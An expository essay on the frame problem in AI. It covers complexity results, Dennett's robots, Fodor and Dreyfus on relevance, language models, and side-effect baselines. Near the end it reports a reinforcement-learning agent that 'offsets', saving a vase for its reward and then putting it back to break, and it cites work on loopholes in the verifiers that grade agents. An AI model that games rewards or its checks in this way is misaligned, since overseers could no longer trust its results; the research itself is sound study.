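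Dean and Boddy had conjectured that one very restricted version of this problem could be solved in polynomial time. In this version, only one fact is true at the start, and each action replaces one fact with another, like a robot moving from room to room. Each move on the list happens exactly once, and some moves must come before others. The problem is to decide whether the robot could end up in a given room.

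Nebel and Backstrom proved that even this is NP-complete. They started from a known hard problem, finding a route through a one-way network that uses at most one corridor from each of several forbidden pairs. Suppose corridors a and b form such a pair, and a comes first on some route. Requiring the robot to attempt b before a then rules out any route that uses both. Deciding whether the robot *must* end up in the room is co-NP-complete. The moves have no complicated conditions and the initial state is fully known, so all the difficulty comes from the order of the moves not being fully specified.

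Checking a plan can be much easier than predicting the results of an arbitrary list of actions, because a valid plan never has the robot attempt a move from the wrong room. If each action has just one set of preconditions and effects, the following test is enough. For each precondition p of each action e:

1. p is true initially, or an action that must come before e makes it true.
2. No other action that could come either before or after e makes p false.
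3. If an action that must come before e makes p false, some action between that one and e makes it true again.

Nebel and Backstrom proved, by induction on the number of preconditions, that if every precondition passes the test, every action can be carried out in every allowed order. The proof shows that the test is not circular, even though it assumes that all the other actions work as intended when it checks a precondition. For ten actions, the test checks pairs and triples of actions instead of millions of sequences. The same technique finds the facts that are certain to hold after a valid plan.

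But side effects often may or may not happen, and they may require several conditions at once. A room with many ventilation ducts, for example, might become stuffy only if all of them are blocked. Nebel and Backstrom state that deciding whether a set of facts could all be true at the same time before some action is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even if the plan passes the test. They leave the proof to the reader as "a not completely trivial exercise".

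### Searching for the nearest state

Updating by minimal change, as in Winslett's method, requires an additional search. To show that the lamp might be off after an action, we need to find a new state in which it is off and the constraints hold, then show that no nearer state satisfies the constraints. If a candidate state changes ten fluents, we must rule out 1,023 smaller sets of those changes, and we may have to do this for many candidates.

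Eiter and Gottlob (1992), in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals*, analysed how much computation methods of this kind take. Their follow-up, *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (1993), covers questions such as "if p₁ were true, then if p₂ were true, would q be true?", which correspond to a sequence of revisions. Evaluating these is Π₂ᵖ-complete, where Π₂ᵖ is related to Σ₂ᵖ as co-NP is to NP. If the questions can also contain negated conditionals, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

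A modeller can avoid this search by writing acyclic causal rules that each determine a single fluent, because the program can then compute the new state directly.

### Effects with probabilities

Some actions have several possible outcomes. If we know how likely each one is, we can calculate the probability of a new state s′ by multiplying the probability of each old state s by the probability that the action leads from s to s′, then adding up the results. With 20 fluents, a full table of these transitions has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) entries for each action.

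A dynamic Bayesian network is usually far smaller. It has two copies of each fluent, one before the action and one after, with an arrow to each fluent from every fluent that directly influences it. Each fluent after the action has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the fluents that influence it.

The frame problem comes back here, as Boutilier and Goldszmidt explain in *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations* (1996). Suppose that dropping a held, fragile object breaks it. Whether the object is broken afterwards depends on whether it was broken, held and fragile before, so the table has eight rows. Only two describe the effect of dropping it. The other six state that an object that isn't both held and fragile stays as it was. The network also needs arrows and tables to state that every fluent that dropping doesn't affect, such as whether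 the robot has glue, keeps its value.

Boutilier and Goldszmidt let the user specify only the real effects and have a program fill in the rest. This saves typing, but the network stays large, especially if a single network covers every action. Repairing an object requires glue, so glue becomes an influence on "broken" whatever the action is. The table now has 16 rows for each action, or 1,600 rows for 100 actions, even if only dropping and repairing affect whether the object is broken. They replace the table with a smaller branching diagram, which has an "else" branch for all the other actions, where the object stays as it was. If the conditions of the actions are simple conjunctions, the diagram is about the same size as Reiter's successor state axiom.

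The networks can also represent the coin flip that Reiter's basic method couldn't. If "heads" and "tails" are separate fluents, each with probability one half and no arrow between them, the network gives a one-in-four chance that the coin lands both ways up. An arrow from "heads" to "tails" fixes this. Boutilier and Goldszmidt use the same kind of arrow for ramifications, for example from the location of a briefcase to the location of its contents. These arrows are necessary when an action's uncertain effects are correlated, but are only a convenience when its effects are certain.

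Inertia can also be probabilistic. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a common rule in which a true fluent is still true after time Δ with probability e^(−λΔ), where λ measures how quickly facts of that kind stop holding. If λ is 0.01 per hour for a parked car, the chance that the car is still there is about 90% after ten hours and 37% after a hundred. The calculation doesn't require any information about what might have moved the car. The rule no longer fits once we have specific information, such as a report that a tow truck came by.

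Even a small network can be slow to evaluate, because fluents that start out independent can become linked. If a robot may drop a tray of glasses, the condition of each glass becomes evidence about the others, so the program can't treat them separately. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk found in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that the difficulty of evaluating a plan also depends on its form, for instance whether it contains loops or leaves the order of some actions open.

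### What the worst case means for ordinary plans

These theorems imply that no method is both always right and always fast unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. They don't establish how often the hard cases come up.

The numbers above are manageable for small problems. At a microsecond per case, a computer can go through all the possibilities for 20 unknown facts in about a second, and all the orders of ten actions in about four seconds. But 40 unknown facts would take nearly 13 days, and 60 would take over 36,000 years.

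The program may not need to consider every combination of the 60 unknown facts. Regression finds the initial facts that a given question depends on, and if only three of the unknown facts matter, the program has eight cases to check.

Nebel and Backstrom suggest that a planner would never produce the complicated orderings in their proof, although it could. Under the same severe restrictions, finding a plan takes only polynomial time, and every solution is a simple sequence. This is less reassuring when several people or programs act without coordinating, because nobody has planned the combined order.

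### Approximations that can miss an effect

When exact projection is too slow, the program has to approximate. For someone looking for side effects, an approximation is sound if it never misses an effect that the model allows. (Logicians usually call a method sound if everything it concludes is correct, which is a different requirement.)

One sound method marks each fluent as true, false or unknown, instead of keeping a list of possible states. An effect definitely happens if its condition is known to be true. If the condition is unknown, the effect may happen, so the fluent becomes unknown unless it already had the value the effect would give it. With 20 unknown facts, the program updates one partial description instead of about a million complete ones. This approximation brings planning with partly known states back down from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete.

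The method never misses an effect, provided that we read "unknown" as "may have changed", but it can raise false alarms. Suppose a robot vacuums a spill if it is dry and mops it if it is wet, and the floor ends up clean either way. If we don't know whether the spill is wet, neither condition is known to be true. The method can't reason by cases, so it can't conclude that the floor will be clean.

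When the order of actions isn't fully fixed, Dean and Boddy's procedure computes two sets of facts in polynomial time. The "strong" set is meant to contain only facts that are certain to hold, and the "weak" set is meant to contain every fact that might. Nebel and Backstrom tested the procedure on a valid five-action plan that is certain to make three facts true. At the end of the plan, the strong set contained only one of those facts, while the weak set contained all three. We would use the weak set to look for side effects.

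Many natural shortcuts are unsound:

- Projecting only from the most likely initial state misses whatever happens in the others.
- Trying one order of the actions misses effects that need a different order.
- Stopping after three links of a causal chain would miss the fire alarm in Thielscher's example of the imploding television.
- Running a thousand random simulations has about a 90% chance of missing an effect with a probability of one in 10,000.

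Treating linked fluents as independent can also hide an effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a storm blocks both of a room's ducts, and otherwise both stay clear. A program that tracks each duct separately gives each a 10% chance of being blocked, multiplies the two, and calculates a 1% chance that the room becomes stuffy. If it ignores effects with a probability below 5%, it will leave this one out.

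## How can a reasoner tell which consequences are relevant?

A program that can't trace every consequence of a plan has to leave some out, ideally the irrelevant ones. The epistemological frame problem is how to tell which consequences are relevant. Dennett (1984) introduced the problem in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots.

### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 knows this but doesn't realise that the bomb will come out with the battery.

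The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. R1D1 proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

The third robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers yell at it, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and adding each new one to a list, and then the bomb goes off.

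R1's mistake is a case of the ramification problem, since the bomb moves with the wagon just as the spoon moves with the cup. R1 presumably had the rule it needed, because it worked out that the battery would move with the wagon. But it applied the rule only to the object it was trying to retrieve.

R1D1 applies its rules to everything and runs out of time. The law of inertia would make its proof about the walls unnecessary. But the fact about the wheels is a real consequence of the plan, and the plan has endlessly many consequences like it.

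R2D1 has to derive and inspect an implication before deciding to ignore it, so sorting implications takes at least as long as deducing them. To save time, a robot has to ignore most implications without looking at them.

Regression, the method of working backward from a question, would have saved the battery. If we ask whether the battery will survive, the rules about explosions lead us to check whether it will be near the bomb, and we never consider the colour of the walls. But regression only helps with the questions someone asks, so we wouldn't learn that the bomb is now next to the designers unless someone also asked about them.

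Dennett's other main example is making a midnight snack. He knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that opening the refrigerator doesn't cause a nuclear explosion, but he doesn't run through such facts while making a sandwich. Yet if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive, he would have acted differently. His behaviour is sensitive to a huge amount of information, so something in him must use that information without checking thousands of facts one after another.

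### Why anything might matter

Jerry Fodor argued that this ability is a serious problem for the theory that thinking is computation. He started from a contrast between thinking and perception, which he summarises in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after we measure them, so the visual system can't be using everything we know. Fodor calls such a system "encapsulated" because it has access to only a limited store of information, which makes it easier to keep its computations short.

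Thinking in general isn't encapsulated. Fodor compares it to scientific discovery, where evidence from one field can turn out to bear on a question in another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any fact a reasoner knows might bear on the consequences of an action, given the right background beliefs.
2. So no boundary drawn in advance can separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones.
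3. Classical computation operates on the local features of sentences, such as which symbols they contain and in what order.
4. Whether a fact is relevant isn't a local feature. It depends on what else the reasoner believes.
5. So a classical program that is sure to find the relevant facts must consult its whole stock of beliefs, which would take far too long.
6. People find relevant facts quickly, so this can't be how they think.

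Suppose a robot is about to lift a cup by its handle. If someone glued the handle on yesterday and the glue takes two days to set, then today's date, which seems irrelevant, determines whether the cup will fall. The robot can't tell from the sentence "today is Tuesday" alone that the date matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection that search engines go through billions of pages in a fraction of a second, so a program can have access to everything without reading everything. An index would let a robot find every fact about glue as soon as it looked up "glue", but a robot thinking about a cup would still need a reason to look that up.

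Fodor also described the difficulty as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A robot that has traced ten consequences can't tell whether the eleventh is the one that matters. Until it has found all the changes, it can't safely assume that everything else stayed the same. A program using a model with a fixed list of fluents and rules can stop when no more rules apply, but that doesn't give a stopping point to someone who doubts that the model is complete.

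Steps 5 and 6 are the most doubtful. A program may need to consult everything if it must never miss a relevant fact, but people often miss relevant facts.

### The regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar conclusion from the way relevance depends on context. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the robot can now fill the cup. If the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the newly exposed surface under the cup matters more.

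A programmer could list what is relevant in each context, but then the robot would have to recognise which context it was in. It might look for a cloth, but a cloth could mean that someone is cleaning the cupboard, drying the dishes or keeping a teapot warm. To interpret the cloth, the robot would have to use other features to recognise the wider context of what is going on in the kitchen. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

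A robot with one job avoids the regress because its designers chose its context in advance. This is why Dreyfus was unimpressed by successes in chess and in small artificial worlds, where the facts that could be relevant are fixed from the start.

Dreyfus drew his own explanation of how people avoid the regress from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. On this view, a skilled person is already absorbed in an activity and responds directly to what it calls for, without first listing neutral facts and working out which ones matter. Physics World quotes Dreyfus as claiming that Heideggerian AI "shows why [the frame problem] doesn't occur".

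Rodney Brooks's robots of the 1980s and 1990s, which responded directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a detailed internal model, seemed a step in this direction. But Dreyfus thought they avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because they responded to fixed features of the environment and not to changes in what those features meant.

Dreyfus's account fits familiar activities such as making tea better than it fits planning. R1 has to foresee what will happen if it pulls the wagon, before there is anything to respond to. An experienced porter might check out of habit what else is on a wagon, but habit doesn't explain how anyone foresees the side effects of something they have never done.

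### Did the philosophers change the subject?

Several AI researchers replied that none of this was the frame problem. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, quotes Hayes's remark that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas".

McCarthy's *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) was friendlier. He agreed with almost everything in Dennett's paper that he hadn't commented on, but wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem of stating what doesn't change. He considered this problem "essentially solved" by formalising nonmonotonic reasoning. For the wider problem, he liked McDermott's name, the "prediction problem". He was too optimistic about the narrow problem, since Hanks and McDermott published the Yale shooting problem the following year. But he was right that a solution to the narrow problem doesn't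 fail because it leaves the wider one unsolved.

Dennett had anticipated the complaint about the name. He distinguished the "frame problem proper" from what Hayes called "the whole pudding", and said he was writing about the latter. He argued that if solutions to the narrow problem only move the difficulty elsewhere, the name should go to the difficulty that remains.

There is some evidence that the difficulty has moved to drawing up the list of causes. Reiter's axioms depend on the causal completeness assumption, which Lormand considers "implausibly bold".

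McCarthy also suggested dividing the work between two programs. One would search for an argument that the robot should do something, and the other, which he called a "Missouri program", would only check the argument. In Dennett's example, it would check that the planned steps involving the refrigerator lead to a snack.

This division is attractive because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But a proof that the robot will get its snack doesn't have to mention any side effects. And if the argument relies on defaults, such as that food in the refrigerator is safe to eat, the checker has to search what the robot knows for facts that override them, for example, that the turkey is poisoned.

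### Thinking for long enough

Another reply is that the wider problem is real but nobody has to solve it perfectly. McDermott pointed out that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players constantly do.

In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Steven Pinker adds that Fodor sets the wrong standard by comparing everyday thinking to science, whose achievements belong to a whole community working over millennia. If common sense is much less impressive than science, there may be no gap between it and what computation can do.

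This reply belongs to the tradition of bounded rationality, which asks how an agent with limited time and memory should think. Such an agent should stop thinking when further thought would probably take more time and effort than it is worth. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who replied to Fodor along these lines in 1996, had already developed a theory in which relevance comes in degrees. Information is more relevant the more it changes what we believe and the less effort it takes to process. In their account, the mind follows up whatever comes to it easily and looks promising, and stops when it has found enough. This gives Hamlet's problem an ordinary answer, although the answer will sometimes be wrong.

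However, a stopping rule helps only if something else has already put the relevant facts near the front of the search. Suppose a robot knows a million facts, can examine a hundred a second, and stops after ten seconds. It will examine 1,000 facts. If it takes them in random order, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the fact that the bomb is on the wagon.

Fodor's main objection to heuristics, rules of thumb that usually but not always work, was that using one to limit how much a program considers leaves unexplained why the limit falls in the right place. He also argued that a reasoner would need to decide which heuristic to use, then how to make that decision, and so on without end.

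The second argument is weak. Designers could build a robot to look at what is on top of anything it is about to move. It wouldn't choose this heuristic each time, any more than we choose to blink. The first argument is harder to answer, because we still want to know how the designers knew that looking there would be useful.

The philosopher Richard Samuels thinks Fodor sets too high a standard. Encapsulation is one way to keep computation manageable, but a program can also have access to all its information and examine only a little of it at a time. It isn't guaranteed to pick the right information, but neither are people. They may well fail in exactly the cases where a classical program would, when the answer depends on too many beliefs at once.

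Sheldon Chow, whom the encyclopedia cites alongside Fodor's answer to heuristics, replies that this explains people's failures better than their successes. He separates three problems that are easy to confuse:

- **Considering few enough things.** Heuristics can solve this, since any rule that stops early will do.
- **Knowing what is in fact relevant.** Chow thinks that people don't generally solve this, so no theory of the mind has to explain how they do.
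- **Having useful information come to mind at the right time.** People do solve this, and Chow thinks the explanation lies in how their knowledge is organised.

For example, if a robot stores the fact about the bomb with its other facts about the wagon, it will recall the bomb when it thinks about the wagon. A simple search then works well, because most of the relevant facts are already stored together.

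I find this division convincing, but it implies that a way of organising memory that works for making sandwiches may not be good enough for a plan that could hurt someone. Chow notes that when the stakes are high, as in science, people stop trusting whatever comes to mind and investigate slowly.

### Many processes at once

Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that the mind can find relevant facts without a central process to search for them. They drew on Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run in parallel and compete to put information into a shared workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the winning information to all of them, and each responds if it has something to contribute. The blog post *global workspace beats frame problem* (Conscious Entities, 2010) discusses their proposal.

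Suppose R1 worked this way and was considering whether to pull the wagon. The workspace broadcasts the plan to every process. A process that tracks which objects are on which others responds that the bomb is on the wagon, and this response wins the competition. When the workspace broadcasts it, a process that deals with danger responds. The process that deals with wall colours does nothing, and no other process has to check whether it has anything to contribute.

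This design avoids R2D1's mistake because the robot doesn't have to list what to ignore. It also allows for indirect connections. In the cup example, planning to lift the cup by the handle might remind the robot of the glue, which might then remind it of the date.

Shanahan and Baars have a good reply to the claim that a system with access to all its information must be too slow. They are less convincing on why the right process wins. If a hundred processes respond to the wagon, the one concerned with the bomb has to beat the other 99, and whether it does depends on how strongly each responds. Evolution or learning might set those strengths well, but then explaining relevance is largely a matter of explaining how they did it.

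### When is a smaller model good enough?

In *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, Icard and Goodman (2015) define relevance mathematically. They assume that a reasoner's causal knowledge forms one large probabilistic network, and ask which smaller network the reasoner should use for a given question.

Let P be the full model, P* a smaller one, and c(P*) the cost of using the smaller one. The best choice is the P* that minimises

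**KL(P ‖ P*) + c(P*).**

The first term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the smaller model's answer to the question is from the full model's. It is zero if both models give the same probabilities. A variable belongs in the model if it improves the answer by more than the penalty for including it.

Some variables can be ignored without any loss of accuracy. In one example, if Mary is going cycling, she is likely to have her bicycle with her and to wear cycling gloves. Once we know she is going cycling, knowing whether she is wearing gloves doesn't change how likely she is to have her bicycle, so we can ignore the gloves when reasoning about the bicycle.

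Other variables are relevant but not worth including. The weather today might depend on the air pressure yesterday, the day before and so on without limit. Icard and Goodman calculated the best number of days to include in a simple model of this. With a penalty of 0.02 bits for each day included, the best number was never more than three in the cases they plotted, even when the weather changed slowly.

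Suppose we see Mary wearing cycling gloves and want to know whether she has her bicycle. She might be wearing them only because she lost her usual gloves. With one setting of the probabilities, the full model gives a 67% chance that she has the bicycle. If we leave out the possibility that she lost her usual gloves, the chance rises to 95%.

The smaller model is much less accurate, but it can still lead to better guesses. Icard and Goodman consider an agent that answers by drawing a single random sample from its model, so that it says "yes" with the probability the model gives. Using unrounded probabilities, the chance of a correct guess is:

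- **Full model:** 0.673 × 0.673 + 0.327 × 0.327 ≈ 56%
- **Smaller model:** 0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045 ≈ 66%

The smaller model does better because it makes the agent say "yes" more often, and "yes" is the likelier answer. This benefit depends on the agent's odd way of guessing, since an agent that always gave the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either model. Icard and Goodman acknowledge that the difference between 67% and 95% could matter a lot if a mistake about the bicycle would be serious.

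Icard and Goodman also compare their theory with experiments on people, who tend to ignore other possible causes when they predict an effect from one cause, but consider them when they diagnose the cause of an effect. In the simplest model, an agent that ignores an alternative cause loses an average of 0.36 bits in prediction, but 0.92 bits in diagnosis if the effect has a 5% chance of happening by itself, so it makes sense to be more careful in diagnosis. The theory matches the experiments only roughly, because with some settings of the probabilities, an agent that guesses from a single sample loses more in prediction than in diagnosis.

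A measure based on bits can be misleading when a reasoner is looking for side effects. Suppose the full model gives an explosion a probability of 1 in 100, and the smaller model gives it 1 in 1,000. The divergence is only about 0.02 bits, the same as the penalty for one day in the weather example, so the reasoner might accept a model that understates the probability of an explosion tenfold. Icard and Goodman's other measure, the loss in expected utility, can reflect how serious an explosion would be if someone has included explosions in the utilities.

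A more basic difficulty is that the reasoner needs the full model to calculate either loss, and using that model takes too much computation. The theory therefore defines a good selection without providing a method for making one.

### Do language models answer Fodor?

*From Word Models to World Models* (2023) raised the same question about language, asking how people who hear about a new situation build a small model of it that draws on just enough of what they know.

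One possible answer is that minds build small models as needed. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, citing 2023 work by their coauthor, the philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson. In their system, a language model finds the relevant background knowledge and writes a short probabilistic program, and a standard algorithm then calculates the answers.

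The system was tested on stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons. After reading who had won which matches, participants judged how strong the athletes were and who would win next. In the third experiment, other people had added details to the stories, such as that an athlete had just taken an energy drink. The system had no built-in variable for energy drinks. The language model supplied the idea that the drink would affect the match in which the athlete took it, and the program included a boost to pulling strength.

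The system's judgments were closer to people's than those of the same language model used alone, and the difference was largest in the third experiment. Wong and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at finding relevant knowledge than at combining it consistently. For example, the language model alone sometimes reversed its judgment of a fast runner after a single surprising loss.

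If this is right, a machine can do at least some of what Fodor thought was most mysterious. Language models run on ordinary computers, so they contradict any claim that *no* computation can find relevant information quickly. In a standard language model, each piece of text can influence how the model processes any later piece within its input limit, so nobody has to decide beforehand which pieces might be connected.

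But Fodor's argument was about classical computation, which applies rules to sentences. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of learned numbers, so its success is compatible with his claim that the classical approach fails. Dreyfus could say something similar, since nobody wrote rules for identifying the model's context. However, he also thought that people find things relevant because they have bodies and needs, and a model trained on text has neither.

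None of this explains how the model finds what is relevant. Part of the answer may be that writers have already done some of the selecting. People write that energy drinks give athletes a boost, but hardly ever that opening a refrigerator doesn't cause a nuclear explosion. A model trained on their text could learn which connections people consider worth mentioning. This wouldn't explain how people select those connections, or how the model applies what it has learned to a new case.

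Performance tests can't settle how a reasoner tells which consequences are relevant. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) turns the frame problem into a written prompt, but a good answer doesn't reveal how the model produced it. Dennett compared philosophers who skip this kind of question to someone who explains a magic trick by saying that the magician only *appears* to saw the lady in half. A machine that can do the task is useful, partly because we can inspect its workings, but having one doesn't yet explain how the task is done.

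Wong and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and didn't compare their system with the reasoning models then available, which they expected to do better. Their system often copied the structure of the examples in its prompt. It also had trouble with the fact that a pulled shoulder affects only later matches, until they gave it a library of functions for reasoning about time.

Finally, they measured success by agreement with people. This is the right measure for a theory of how people think, but a system that matched people perfectly would also overlook whatever people overlook.

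## What counts as a side effect of a plan?

A side effect of a plan is a change it causes that isn't part of its goal. Even a reasoner with a complete model and unlimited time couldn't give a definite list of a plan's side effects until someone decided which properties of the world count (the vocabulary), what to compare the outcome with (the baseline), and how far ahead to look (the time horizon).

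### Fridgeons

In 1987, Fodor invented a property that shows how much an action's effects depend on the vocabulary used to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time. When he switches the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a full list of what the switch changes would need an entry for each particle.

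Fodor was attacking the law of inertia. People usually justify the law by saying that most things stay the same when someone acts, but that claim is false if the vocabulary includes the word "fridgeon".

Shanahan's reply, from 1997, is that the effect on fridgeons is easy to write down. For example, one formula covers every particle:

x is a fridgeon in s if and only if x is a particle and the fridge is on in s.

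A program can store whether the fridge is on and work out the rest only if someone asks, so fridgeons don't bring back the need for thousands of frame axioms. But this doesn't settle whether fridgeons belong on a list of side effects. They do change, and they aren't part of anyone's goal.

One option is to list only changes in stored facts and leave out whatever follows by definition, so switching on the fridge counts as changing one fact. Sharafi and Shahbazi's theorem about defined terms implies that this shorter list loses no information as long as the definitions aren't circular.

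However, the theorem assumes that the basic terms have already been chosen. We could instead store whether each particle is a fridgeon, add a constraint that either all of them are or none are, and define "the fridge is on" as "some particle is a fridgeon". This model describes the same possible worlds, but flipping the switch changes the stored fact about every particle.

Leaving out defined terms can also remove the effects we care about most. If "stuffy" is a defined term, the short list of side effects from moving the bookcase includes the blocked duct but not the stuffy room.

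The encyclopedia compares fridgeons to an older puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He introduced the word "grue", which before some time t applies only to green things, and after t only to blue things. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds after t.

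Grue causes trouble for inertia too. Suppose t is midnight, and a robot leaves a green cup on the table overnight. If "green" persists by default, the cup is still green in the morning and has stopped being grue, but if "grue" persists by default, the cup has turned blue. Fridgeons only make the list of changes longer, whereas grue leads to contradictory predictions about the cup's color.

Goodman concluded that induction works only with the right predicates, and Fodor's example supports the same conclusion about inertia. We want to rule out fridgeons and grue, but the encyclopedia leaves open what principle would justify excluding them.

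In practice, someone decides which changes count as side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examines the automatic tests that grade AI agents on office and app tasks. He defines the effect of a run as the set of record changes it makes, but ignores fields such as ids and timestamps that have no meaning for the task. Ignoring these fields is sensible for a payment app, but in an archive of legal evidence, the time when someone last modified a file might be what has to stay the same.

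### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied the choice of baseline in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They wanted the agent to avoid needless disruption without a designer having to list every possible disruption, and they relate this to the frame problem. At each step, their agent receives

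**r − β · d(s, s′),**

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

They compare three choices of s′:

- **Starting state:** how things were when the agent began.
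- **Inaction:** how things would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** how things would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action, but had acted as it did until then.

Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase, which will break if it reaches the end. Considering only whether the vase is broken, each baseline gives the following list of changes:

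| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the vase, and it breaks | vase broken | nothing | nothing |
| The agent takes the vase off the belt | nothing | vase saved | vase saved |
| The agent takes the vase off, then puts it back, and it breaks | vase broken | nothing | vase saved, then vase broken |

(The last column assumes that the comparison looks far enough ahead to see the vase break.)

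In the first row, comparing the outcome with the starting state wrongly counts the broken vase as the agent's side effect, since the vase would have broken anyway. An agent that expects to be held responsible for such changes has a reason to interfere. In one experiment, a belt carried sushi to a hungry person, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it took the sushi off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off under two of the three measures of difference, because the person eating it would have counted as an irreversible change.

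The inaction baseline gives the right answer in the first row but shows no side effect in the third, where the agent put the vase back on the belt, because the vase ends up broken with or without the agent. This baseline also gives the agent a bad incentive. Once the agent takes the vase off the belt, the vase is intact in the actual world but soon broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every later step until it lets the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for taking the vase off the belt, and with five of the eight penalties they tried, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back. They call this "offsetting".

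With the stepwise inaction baseline, none of the eight penalties led to offsetting, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline for this reason, and because an agent that does nothing is then never penalized.

But stepwise inaction is less suited to describing a whole plan. Suppose a robot opens a door, fetches a cup and closes the door behind it. The list of side effects has two entries for the door, one for opening it and one for closing it, although the door ends up as it began. The inaction baseline leaves the door off the list, as most people would want. Undoing a change is good in the door example but bad in the vase one, and the agent can't use a general rule about baselines to tell which case it is in.

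The two inaction baselines also depend on what "doing nothing" means. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would spill it too. Staying on the road would be a better default, but they say such defaults are hard to define in a way that works for every task.

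*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a way to insure what AI agents do, in which each action has its own default. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for paying an invoice it is to prepare the payment for someone to approve. A contract fixes these defaults in advance, because otherwise the agent's operator could wait and choose whichever default made the action look least risky.

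Definitions of harm have the same problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a 2025 paper on what an AI's behaviour reveals about its beliefs, measures the harm of a decision by how much better off someone would have been under a default decision. If the default for a driver is to crash, almost anything the driver does counts as harmless.

The starting state is at least easy to know, because the agent only has to remember it. The other two baselines describe events that never happened, so the agent needs a model to predict them. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model in their small grid worlds.

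### When do we stop looking?

Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and it breaks two steps later. Stepwise inaction doesn't count the breakage as a side effect if we compare only the present states. Right after the action, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted. When the vase breaks, it has been on the belt since before the agent's latest action, so stepwise inaction treats the breakage as something that would have happened anyway.

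Krakovna and colleagues detect delayed side effects by simulating two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in either. An earlier method by Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment. If an action causes a vase to break two steps later, comparing the futures one step ahead would miss the breakage, because the vase is still intact in both, but comparing them two steps ahead would count it as a side effect.

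An effect can also leave the list as the cut-off moves. Suppose a robot turns on a bath tap at noon and leaves, and the bath overflows at 12:15. Someone comes home at one, drains the bath and mops the floor. Compared with a day when nobody touches the tap:

| Cut-off | What is different |
|---|---|
| 12:10 | there is more water in the bath |
| 12:20 | the bath is full and the floor is wet |
| noon the next day | nothing, unless the water stained the ceiling below |

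If we included anything that was different at any time before the cut-off, the list would keep the flood, but it would also include every position the robot's arm passed through on its way to the tap.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step and give later steps less weight, which avoids a sharp cut-off. A step that is k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A permanent difference that starts n steps from now therefore has a total weight of γⁿ. If γ is 0.99, a difference that starts in 100 steps has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and one that starts in 1,000 steps has about 0.004%. Every effect keeps some weight, but whoever chooses γ still decides how much the distant ones matter.

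Predicting an action's later effects also requires an assumption about what the agent will do next. Suppose the robot plans to turn on the bath tap at noon and turn it off at 12:12. If we simulate what follows the first action and assume the robot does nothing more, the simulated bath overflows, and we wrongly count a flood as a side effect of a plan that prevents it.

*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. It defines an action's effect as the difference between the events expected after that action and those expected under a reference, over a fixed number of steps. Only the first action differs, and a fixed policy chooses the rest. An event gets a positive number if the action makes it more likely and a negative number if it makes it less likely. If the policy turns off the tap at 12:12, no flood happens, so the definition doesn't count one as an effect.

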